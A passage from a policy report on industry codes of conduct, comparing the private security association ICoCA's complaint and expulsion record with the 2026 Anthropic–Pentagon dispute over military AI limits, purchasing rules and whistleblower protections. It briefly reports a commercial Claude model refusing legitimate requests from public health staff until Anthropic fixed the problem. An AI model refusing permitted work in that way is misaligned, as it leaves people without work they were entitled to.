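ICoCA's several published counts of complaints do not agree. ICoCA (2023) gives figures for 2022, and later tables in the same format cover 2023 and 2025. The figures below also draw on the complaints page and the annual report.

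| Source | Complaints in the period | Total so far | Total alleging a breach of the Code | Total against members | Companies expelled in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for 2022 | 5 | 43 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Table for 2023 | 2 | 45 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| Complaints page, 2024 | 5 | 48 since 2015 | 10 | 48 | Not given |
| Table for 2025 | 14 | 57 | 19 | 23 | 1 |
| Annual report, November 2024 to October 2025 | 9 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0 |

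The Association's complaint figures are inconsistent. If 14 of the 57 complaints arrived in 2025, it should have had 43 by the end of 2024, but it had already reported 45 a year earlier. The complaints page shows 48, with headings that imply all of them concerned members, while the table for 2025 shows only 23 that did.

The annual report covers a different twelve months from the table for 2025. It also lists separately nine further complaints that ICoCA refused because they were not about security companies. ICoCA does not explain how its counts relate to each other. By any of these counts, it has received fewer than 60 complaints in about ten years.

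### Whether the Association has expelled anyone for abuse

The Association's published figures do not show that it has ever suspended or expelled a company for abuse. The yearly tables count expulsions but not suspensions, and the only possible reasons they list for expulsion are failing to submit the yearly self-assessment and failing to cooperate in good faith.

ICoCA expelled five companies in 2022. It gave lack of cooperation as the reason for one, and gave no reason for the other four or for its single expulsion in 2025. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the unexplained expulsions were for violence by a company's guards. If other companies don't know which offence led to an expulsion, it is unlikely to deter them from committing the same offence.

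### Why there are so few complaints

The Association's companies may behave well. Staff told the board in April 2026 that they rarely found significant problems when companies renewed their certificates, because the companies were under continuous monitoring and had met the requirements before. But that monitoring relies partly on complaints, so the low number of problems found at renewal and the low number of complaints are not independent evidence of good conduct.

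Companies themselves also report very few incidents. ICoCA lists five that they reported in 2024, two involving force. That is surprisingly few for an industry whose guards often carry guns and work in dangerous places, unless the list includes only the most serious cases.

Many people who might complain have probably never heard of the Association. To complain, a villager would have to know the name of the guard's employer, that it had joined a code, and that an office in Geneva took complaints. MacLeod and van Amstel found that some certified companies did not even publish their own grievance procedures. Employees are more likely to know that their employer is a member, which may be why labour disputes, such as those over unpaid wages, are among the main subjects of complaints.

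Language is a smaller obstacle. The Association's staff speak English, French, Spanish, Italian and German, and may ask a local civil society member to help with other languages. But the Association has no such member in many of the countries where its companies work.

Fear is harder to overcome, particularly where a mine or oil company is the main local employer. The Association tries to keep complainants anonymous, but it sometimes cannot pursue a complaint without revealing personal details to the company. In those cases it lets the complainant withdraw, which protects them but leaves the abuse unexamined.

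Confidentiality may discourage complaints. Everyone involved must promise in writing not to discuss the process with outsiders. Under the procedure, a public register lists only the date, company, type of violation and outcome. A farmer who won an apology and medical costs could not tell the neighbours how, so they would have less reason to complain themselves.

The sudden increase in 2025 also makes the earlier low numbers look less reassuring. All 14 complaints that year alleged a violation of the Code, compared with five of the first 45. Open concerns about staff misconduct rose from one in the 2023 table to ten in the 2025 table. This may not mean that guards were behaving worse, because the Association had more companies by then and was working with more local groups. The increase is a good sign if it means that more people now know how to complain.

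### The case for quiet correction

The Association would say that expulsions are a poor measure of its work. According to the minutes of ICoCA's *Q4 2023 Board Meeting* (2024), companies usually cooperate with its staff to correct violations. The Association can expel a company that refuses to provide a remedy or whose violation cannot be remedied, but it then loses most of its influence over that company. An expelled company stops sending self-assessments and no longer has to follow the Association's advice, but its guards may keep working at the same site. At the same meeting, directors discussed how to stay involved in countries with large security industries but poor standards.

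This argument is convincing for faults such as a missing policy or a complaints form available only in English. Threatening to expel a company over a form would make little sense, and a company may be more honest if it expects help.

The case for private discussion is much weaker when the complaint concerns violence. A company that can expect a private discussion after each beating has less reason to prevent the next one, especially if it keeps its certificate and the business that comes with it. Companies may also cooperate partly because they fear expulsion, and that fear may fade if the Association never expels anyone for abuse.

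Outsiders cannot assess these effects because the Association rarely publishes what it corrected. It could publish anonymized summaries of what the complainant alleged, what the company changed, and whether the injured person received anything. For serious abuses, its board can already issue a public statement about a company after a review.

### Who could complain about an AI supplier

The farmer knows who broke his arm, or can at least describe the uniform, but a family bereaved by an airstrike could rarely name the developer of the AI involved. Under the Association's rules, the staff would therefore return the family's complaint.

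An AI code could instead accept a complaint that gave only the time and place of the strike. The overseeing body would then ask each member whether its model was in use there. There are only a handful of large developers, so it would not have many to ask. But a developer that sells through an integrator may not know the answer, and one that knows may have promised the ministry not to reveal it.

Employees and soldiers are better placed to complain. An engineer at the developer may know what the contract requires and whether managers ignored a warning. The integrator's engineers know how the approval button works, and the officers know how they use it. But an officer who complained might be admitting to breaching orders.

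Journalists and researchers can combine information from several such people and publish it when the overseeing body does nothing. They have already revealed a good deal about military AI contracts. They can often show that a company supplied a model to a military command, but proving that the model contributed to a particular strike is much harder.

All these people could complain only if an AI code adopted the rule on the Association's website, which accepts complaints from anyone with good reason to suspect a breach. The Association's articles require the complainant to have been personally harmed, which would exclude nearly everyone who could know what happened. That requirement would also bar an engineer's warning about a future strike until the strike had killed someone.

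### Whistleblowers and classified work

Section 4701 of Title 10 of the US Code forbids defence contractors and subcontractors to punish employees for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law related to a Defense Department contract, gross mismanagement of the contract, abuse of authority, and substantial dangers to public health or safety. Employees are protected only if they report to certain people, including members of Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, or the people at their own company who handle misconduct.

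The law does not list journalists or private bodies that oversee industry codes. It also creates no new right to disclose classified information, and an employee who passes it to someone without clearance may go to prison. Much contract work for intelligence agencies is outside Section 4701, although other rules protect some of those workers if they use approved channels. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act gives soldiers similar protection when they report to Congress, an inspector general or their superiors.

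An engineer who discovered the bulk approvals could therefore safely report them to the department's inspector general, who can examine classified records. But the inspector general has no duty to enforce a private code or to tell the overseeing body the findings of an investigation. The approvals might also be lawful, and so may not be the kind of wrongdoing that Section 4701 covers. The engineer would have a stronger case if the contract required separate approvals, because ignoring that term could be evidence of mismanagement or abuse of authority.

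Developers could add their own protections by promising not to dismiss or sue anyone who reports a breach to the overseeing body without revealing secrets, and to free former employees from confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports. These promises would be enforceable if developers wrote them into employment contracts. But they would bind only the developers, so the government could still revoke the security clearance of an engineer who reported a breach.

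### A complaint in the targeting case

Some useful complaints would not need to contain secrets. Suppose the developer in the targeting case has promised to suspend its model if the ministry stops sending monthly figures on how officers approve targets. An engineer could write to the overseeing body: "The figures stopped in June, and our model is still running." The message includes no target, place or military unit. To be safe, the developer and the ministry should agree in the contract that employees may report this much.

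The overseeing body could then ask the developer for proof that it had received the figures. If the developer had none, the body could find a breach without learning what the officers were doing. This would be simpler than the Association's procedure, since nobody would have to establish who harmed whom or review the developer's internal complaints system first.

The Association's deadlines would be far too slow for this case. If the model proposed 10,000 targets a month, it would propose another 20,000 during a 60-day review. An AI code would need a faster rule, such as giving the developer a few days to either produce the missing figures or suspend the model.

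Even this would do little for families who had already lost someone. The overseeing body could offer mediation, but the developer could answer that the officers chose the targets. The ministry would not be a member. The code could require developers to pay into a compensation fund, though the Association has no such fund. A family would still have to show that a member's model was involved, and the ministry would hold the evidence.

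## When the military customer wants the rules, and when it does not

Most security companies join the Association because a customer requires it. In April 2026 the Association's staff told a director that membership was growing largely because of tenders. Clients in Iraq and Somalia in particular increasingly insist on the Association's certificate. The staff estimated that clients account for about 90% of the demand.

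The companies' own choices fit this estimate. Some affiliates never apply for certification because nobody in their market asks for it, and others because they cannot get the ISO certificate it requires. Companies in Uganda have more reason to apply because they expect certification to become compulsory. A few companies join because they share the Association's aims, often after civil society groups have approached them.

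### What each buyer asks for

Some buyers demand membership of the Association, while others are content with a management-system standard or a signature.

| Buyer or authority | What it asks for | Is membership required? |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Conformity with PSC.1 or ISO 18788 for security work abroad | No |
| US State Department | PSC.1 and membership, to bid for its main contract for guarding diplomats | Yes |
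| Britain | Membership in the Foreign Office's own guarding contracts; private clients are only urged to hire companies seeking certification | Only for the Foreign Office's contracts |
| Switzerland | By law, companies based there must sign the Code; some embassies also require certification | Only for some embassy contracts |
| United Nations | Under its 2012 guidelines, companies supplying armed guards must have signed the Code | No |
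| East African Crude Oil Pipeline | Membership for every security company on the project | Yes |

If the Association expelled a company, the company could no longer bid for the State Department's contract, but it could keep guarding Defense Department sites as long as it conformed to one of the standards. The UN guidelines are older than the Association, which may explain why they mention only a signature.

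Switzerland is unusual in regulating companies based on its territory, whoever their customers are. Since September 2015 these companies have had to report planned security work abroad to the government, which can forbid it. The law bans them from taking part in hostilities and from work connected with serious human rights violations. *May private security companies violate human rights a little bit?*, a paper by the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, reports that in the early years officials authorised 400 operations by 30 companies, reviewed seven and refused one. Foraus objects that the word "serious" makes it hard to refuse an operation, while the Code requires companies to respect all human rights. Officials may also have refused only one operation because companies did not propose work they expected the government to forbid.

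The pipeline, which will carry Ugandan oil to the Tanzanian coast, shows that a private buyer can create demand too. Guards in Uganda may carry lethal weapons, and the Association's staff say this leads to more problems with the use of force. They credit the membership rule and the involvement of the oil company TotalEnergies with raising security standards on the project. TotalEnergies also has legal reasons to be careful, because a 2017 French law requires large companies to guard against human rights abuses by their suppliers, and campaigners have used it to sue the company over its Ugandan operations.

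Other corporate clients have been less active. The Association admits clients as observers if they have shown support for its principles, but it has never defined what counts as support. In April the staff suggested asking for clearer evidence, such as a mention of the Association in a client's purchasing documents. A body overseeing an AI code should ask for such evidence from the start, or companies could advertise their support for the code while still buying from uncertified firms.

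### Checking what the contract requires

A purchasing rule achieves little if the buyer does not check whether its contractors follow it. In *Private Security Contractors* (2021), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Defense Department could not readily identify all its private security contracts and the people working under them. The department had also not made any senior official responsible for monitoring whether its offices carried out their oversight duties.

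The department had less excuse for this than it would have with AI, because guards are easier to count than uses of a model and the department had written the rules itself.

### A certificate the Pentagon wants

The Pentagon is more demanding when a supplier's failure would hurt the Pentagon itself. Its contractors hold sensitive but unclassified information, including designs, and foreign hackers have stolen a good deal of it. From the end of 2017, contractors with such information had to meet 110 security requirements, but they mostly vouched for their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently following the rules.

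The same year, the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In 2021 it simplified the scheme after small companies complained about the cost, and in November 2025 it began writing the scheme into contracts. Companies with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most of those with more sensitive information will need a certificate from an outside assessor, and government assessors check companies at the highest level. Under the department's 2025 schedule, the outside certificates become a normal condition of new contracts from November 2026.

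Like PSC.1, CMMC has the weakness that the company chooses and pays its assessor. But a company without the right certificate cannot win the contract. A senior manager must also confirm every year that the company still complies, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case. Contractors must pass the requirement down to any subcontractor that handles the information.

The Pentagon spent six years building a cybersecurity certificate for contractors but has fought a developer over limits that mainly protect others, probably because of who is harmed when each kind of rule fails. A contractor that lies about its cybersecurity exposes the Pentagon's own secrets. If a limit on targeting fails, most of the victims are foreigners, and the failure may even have let the military act faster.

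Some rules in an AI code would serve the Pentagon's interests, as CMMC does. No commander wants a model that proposes the wrong targets, so the department might well ask suppliers for certified tests or incident reports. It already tests each new version of a model before approving it for use.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 with no recorded complaint about its security. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for its ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous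 warfare. With both limits in force, the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work.

The limits were purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what military users asked the model. Claude Gov does record a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software that records them cannot block anything. An auditor with access to the network might be able to use the scores, so a code could build on an existing record.

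In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a lawful-use clause that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Dario Amodei then spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology. Amodei argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

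On 9 January 2026, while his department was still negotiating with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. An exception for Anthropic would then have violated the department's purchasing rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that allows the department to keep a supplier out of its systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which the government might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

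Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to replace them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying they were "very close here".

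### Two courts, two laws

The designation relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation of a product by anyone. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the 2018 act.

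In the California case, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. The government appealed in early April, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). A few days later, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

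Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The government had first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but later dropped that argument. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but argued that it could not trust the company. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott. She added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from whomever it liked.

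On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had no remote switch, but it could change Claude's behaviour in each new version it trained, and the Pentagon would need new versions. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not to punish its speech.

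Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 act showed that Congress meant to cover deceptive conduct, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings apply different definitions, so both can stand, but the judges disagree about why the Pentagon acted. That disagreement matters for a code because a developer that joined one with Anthropic's two limits would announce in advance that it would refuse the lawful-use clause. If Katsas is right, that refusal is a lawful reason to exclude the developer.

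Other contractors have noticed the danger. CCIA, the trade association for computer and communications companies, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for contractors. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

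On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

If both rulings survive, a developer that refuses the lawful-use clause can lose its Pentagon work, including work through contractors, but the government cannot use Section 3252 to make those contractors stop buying from the developer for their other business. A refusal would then cost much less than under the full measures, which Anthropic expected to cost it many times the value of its Pentagon contract.

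### Who took the work, and on what terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpt it published allows the system to be used for all lawful purposes. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and after criticism OpenAI added a ban on deliberately using it for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, and that the Pentagon therefore could not loosen the limits by changing its policies. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic staff that later leaked.

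Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have applied even where the law allowed their use. OpenAI's limit applies where existing rules already require human control, so it adds less to those rules. It could still matter, because the contract might let OpenAI enforce a requirement that had only been department policy.

Less is public about the other suppliers. According to press reports in February, xAI had accepted the lawful-use clause for classified work. Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were among the eight companies that signed the May agreements. Hegseth had already ordered the clause put into every AI contract, so all eight agreements presumably contain it. The Intercept has obtained only OpenAI's contract for classified use, and Biddle reports that it is still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

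Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that under the contracts released in September, engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. By then the Pentagon had begun using leading models tuned for military work, according to Vincent.

The disputed draft's request that OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates" would remove limits from the model, whereas the lawful-use clause removes them from the contract. In 2025 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of their requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military customer has good reasons to want fewer such refusals, since intelligence reports are full of violence and weapons. But a model trained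 to refuse almost nothing would also help with uses that a code forbids. If the contract also allowed those uses and the developer could not see them, the developer would have no way to keep to the code after the sale.

### The case for the government and the case for the supplier

The government argues that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, made the argument more calmly in the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

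Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

A supplier can reply that nobody is obliged to sell. It may know better than its customer where the product fails, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits were based on how the models behaved, including in unusual cases. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. A company may also think a legal use is wrong, particularly when the law is older than the technology. Many outsiders supported Anthropic in court, including former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

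The government's argument is convincing against a supplier that could interrupt a system during an operation, which Lin found Anthropic could not do. The argument is much weaker against a limit that a supplier announces before the sale, since the Pentagon can reject the limit and buy from someone else. In either case, the argument does not require the government to punish the company for refusing.

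The government's democratic objection to developers limiting military use would grow stronger as more developers joined an industry code. When one developer refuses, an elected government loses one supplier. If every capable developer joined a code with the same limits, the government could not buy the forbidden capability at all, and a group of companies would in effect have decided part of its military policy. The objection would carry less weight if a legislature had approved the limits, or if governments had a real share in writing them, as they did with the Code.

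### What the dispute means for the targeting case

The rule proposed earlier for the targeting case lets the developer suspend its model if officers stop approving each target individually. An American developer may no longer be able to promise this. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that a presidential memo in June 2026 required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that American forces depend on. The developer would therefore need the Pentagon's permission to suspend a model over the Pentagon's own conduct.

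A supplier now also takes a risk by asking how its product is used. One of Michael's reasons for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use.

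The developer in the targeting case could learn about the bulk approvals only by asking the integrator this kind of question. A code might help here. If it required every supplier to request the same figures each month, the request would be routine and look less like a challenge to a particular operation.

The developer could also respond to a breach by withholding the next version of its model and leaving the current one running. This would avoid an interruption, but the unit could keep approving targets in batches. Withholding the next version might also concern a court that followed Katsas, who treated the Pentagon's dependence on future versions as part of the risk. The safest time for a developer to insist on a limit is before the military relies on its model. Even then, Henderson's warning suggests that refusing could hurt the developer.

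### Whether other governments could supply the demand

Allied governments could ask for rules that the Pentagon rejects. Several already do so for guards, and the Association had ten member governments by April 2026. A European defence ministry's contracts could require separate approval of each target. That would protect people in that country's wars but not affect the Pentagon's use of the same model.

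Requiring suppliers to join a code would reach further. A company that joins the Association to win a contract from a Swiss embassy has to follow the Code for all its customers. If an ally bought AI only from members of a code with Anthropic's limits, a developer could not sell to that ally and also accept the Pentagon's lawful-use clause. Most developers would probably choose the Pentagon, because the United States spends far more on its military than any of its allies. So several large allies would have to act together, and they would need a developer good enough to replace the ones they lost.

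The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use would depend on its contract, as Constantin notes. European buyers have an alternative to American models in Mistral, a French developer that has been building models for defence. They also have reason to worry about relying on American models. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June, developers in India lost access to them overnight. But an ally that wants a dependable supply may be as reluctant as the Pentagon to let a supplier suspend its model.

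### Whether customers outside government could

The oil pipeline shows that a corporate buyer can impose the Code on every company working for it. But TotalEnergies is hiring guards for its own project and faces lawsuits and bad publicity if they shoot someone. A bank that uses Claude to summarise documents has no such connection to an airstrike.

Investors and several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, which suggests some sympathy. But signing a brief is much easier than changing suppliers, and the trade associations had their own reasons to fear a broad power to exclude contractors. A clearer sign would be a large customer making membership of a military AI code a condition of its contracts, as the pipeline's operator does with guards.

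By contrast, Hegseth tried to turn corporate customers against Anthropic. His order of 27 February would have made every company that sold to the military choose between that business and Anthropic. Many of the largest American companies supply the military in some way, so the order could have cost Anthropic far more than losing its own government contracts would. If Lin's ruling against the boycott survives, companies will at least remain free to prefer a developer that sets limits for their civilian work.

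### What a legislature could do

A legislature could bind the buyer directly, as Congress did for security contractors in 2011. A statute would also answer the democratic objection, because elected politicians would set the limits. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

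So far, Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, it declared a policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use them. In March 2026, after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a broader bill, the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and would restrict lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation. These rules resemble Anthropic's limits but would apply to any company's model.

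The bill would not create demand for a certificate. If Congress banned a use, suppliers would have less need of a code that banned it too. A purchasing law that worked like CMMC could instead bar the Pentagon from buying targeting software unless the supplier held a certificate from an approved auditor and the contract gave that auditor the approval figures. Developers would then have a reason to join a code that provided the certificate, and the Pentagon could not punish them for asking for terms that the law required.

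Such a law would have to cover both the developer and the integrator, whose software contains the approval button. CMMC already makes contractors pass a requirement on to their subcontractors. In the targeting case, doing the same would secure reporting terms that the developer could not get by bargaining, because the integrator would have to accept them to win the ministry's contract. A ministry that left a unit out of its figures would then be hiding the records from Congress's auditors as well as from a supplier.

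## Firms that stay outside, leave or rewrite their own rules

A voluntary code reaches only the firms that join it, unlike a purchasing law, which would reach every supplier that wanted the government's business. Many private security companies lost interest in their industry's code when joining began to mean paying annual dues and accepting outside checks. By September 2013, 708 companies had signed the code, according to *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues, 2013). The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened that month with both requirements for members (ICoCA factsheet).

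Most signatories never joined the Association. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight Mechanism for Private Security Service Providers Begins Operations* (2013) gives a figure of 135 for the launch conference but does not make clear whether it counts only companies. Even if it does, fewer than one in five signatories took part. The Association had 92 member companies at the time of MacLeod and DeWinter-Schmitt's 2019 study.

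| Date | Companies | Certified | Transitional | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | 708 signatories | None | None | None |
| 2019 study | 92 | 16 (in 2018) | Not given | Not given |
| Late 2024 | 157 | 67 | 17 | 73 |
| June 2025 | 170 | 75 | 24 | 71 |
| Late 2025 | 177 | 85 | 22 | 70 |
| April 2026 | 189 | More than half | Not given | Not given |

The 2013 figure covers companies that had declared an intention, while the later ones cover those under some kind of oversight. The fall from 708 to 92 therefore doesn't show that about 600 companies began to behave worse. Some had probably closed, merged or lost their work in Iraq and Afghanistan. Others may have followed the Code but not wanted to pay to have this checked.

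The recent growth is also smaller than it looks, because the later totals include affiliates, which need no certificate. Excluding affiliates, the Association had 84 companies in late 2024 and 107 a year later. If all 92 companies in the 2019 study were full members, the number that had accepted certification fell to 84 before rising to 107.

Companies also leave ICoCA. It had 157 companies at the end of October 2024, and 34 more joined over the next twelve months. That would make 191, but ICoCA counted 177. It reported no expulsions, so about 14 companies must have left or closed. Minutes from ICoCA (2025) record that some affiliates "exited the membership" but give no reasons. A company that expects awkward questions from ICoCA can resign before it has to answer them.

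In Iraq, where clients increasingly insist on certification, most of the larger security companies are now members. At the June 2025 meeting, directors worried about clients who look only for the lowest price. Those clients have little reason to care whether a company has joined.

### Wagner and Vectus

Some of the most violent companies work for customers who would never ask for a certificate. Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes in *The New Humanitarian Actors* (2026) that Wagner's fighters face accusations of mass executions, torture and attacks on civilians. In June 2023 President Putin said that the Russian state had fully financed the group. Wagner could not have lost that customer by breaking the Code, and expulsion from an association in Geneva would not have affected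 it.

Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash in August 2023, two months after leading a mutiny. The Russian defence ministry then took over much of the group's African work through a new force, Africa Corps. A code for companies cannot cover fighters whom a ministry commands directly, so a state can avoid the code by doing the work itself.

The American government has also supported work outside the system it helped build. In March 2025 Haiti's transitional government hired Vectus Global, a company led by Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, to help police fight gangs with armed drones. According to the Harvard clinic, units that Vectus supported had reportedly killed at least 1,243 people, including 17 children, in 141 drone strikes by January 2026. The US State Department gave Vectus an export licence for the work. The department requires Association membership for its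 main contract to guard diplomats, but American export law does not require it for such a licence.

### The contractors at the Gaza aid sites

In May 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an American organisation backed by the United States and Israel, began distributing food in Gaza from four large sites in areas under Israeli military control. These replaced more than 400 sites coordinated by the UN. One American company, Safe Reach Solutions, handled security logistics. Another, UG Solutions, secured the sites and dealt directly with the people who came for food, according to Edith Cowan University's *Humanitarian relief failure in Gaza* (2026).

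Published accounts of the operation do not establish whether either company belonged to the Association. Picard's *In Gaza, Trump Embraces Private Military Contractors* profiled UG Solutions before the sites opened and did not mention the Code. It described a company founded in early 2023 with a post office box for an address, an almost empty website and no apparent experience running checkpoints. Jovana Ranito, who chaired the UN's working group on mercenaries, told Picard that small companies often lack the money for human rights training.

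The UN reported that 2,613 people were killed while seeking aid in Gaza in the five months the foundation operated, and more than 19,000 were injured, mostly near its sites. Witnesses and investigators attributed most of the killings around the sites to Israeli soldiers who fired on crowds, but whistleblowers also accused UG Solutions staff of shooting at civilians. The sites sometimes opened for as little as eight minutes, and people died in stampedes. Rights groups warned the foundation and both contractors that they could be legally liable, in a letter published by the International Commission of Jurists (2025). A Palestinian network of aid groups argued on PNGO Portal (2025) that the scheme contradicted the Montreux Document.

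The foundation denied that its personnel had opened fire. UG Solutions said its staff mainly used bullhorns, sound grenades and pepper spray (NDTV, *Inside An American Mercenary Group Accused Of War Crimes In Gaza*), and could use lethal means only with "sufficient reason to believe their life is in danger" (NDTV, *American Mercenaries In Gaza*). That standard is close to the Code's own rule, but UG Solutions would not publish its full rules of engagement, citing security.

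Membership would have required the company to investigate whenever a guard fired a weapon, and bereaved families could have complained to the Association in Geneva. The Association could also have asked whether the contract broke paragraph 20, which forbids contracts that directly conflict with human rights law. Shannon Bosch, the legal scholar behind the Edith Cowan research, argues that coercive crowd control, intelligence gathering and security screening can turn aid security into a military function. But a review as narrow as the one at North Mara could have cleared the guards without examining the soldiers who did most of the shooting.

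UG Solutions does not seem to have lost its market because of the accusations. The Intercept (2025) reported that after the October 2025 ceasefire the company announced it would keep working in the region. By February 2026 it was reportedly talking to the American-led Board of Peace, which oversees Gaza's reconstruction, about further work. Picard had warned that hiring such companies encourages others to avoid accountability.

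Defenders of the Code can reply that it can help buyers who want a responsible company, such as an oil company that fears lawsuits or an aid agency that needs guards, even though it was never meant to stop every bad one. Many such buyers exist. More than 165 charities and other groups called for an end to the Gaza scheme, according to Newswav's *International charities and NGOs call for end to controversial Israeli-backed aid group*. The Harvard clinic urges the UN and aid organisations to refuse to work with contractors that cannot show they are impartial and independent.

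This is a good reason to have a code, even if better companies are simply more likely to join. But a code helps people only where the buyer cares about it, and the people queuing for food in Gaza could not choose the guards.

### Promises that one company can change

AI firms can quickly rewrite their own rules. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words without announcing it, and a journalist noticed. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said the broader wording had seemed to rule out work it supported, such as cyber defence. That December, it announced a partnership with the drone maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

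In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

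Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. The licence forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and it later extended this to allied countries. Shortly before that first exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool from an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised, but it could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

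Anthropic also loosened its policy before its quarrel with the Pentagon, announcing exceptions for selected government agencies in June 2024. Since then, the important limits have moved from public policies into contracts. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's old and new usage policies, but they usually cannot read the contracts.

Each company had reasons for its decision, and some of the old rules were crude. A ban on all military use, for example, would have stopped a military hospital from using AI to summarise patient notes. But none of the companies needed anyone else's consent to change its rules.

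### Whether a joint code would last longer

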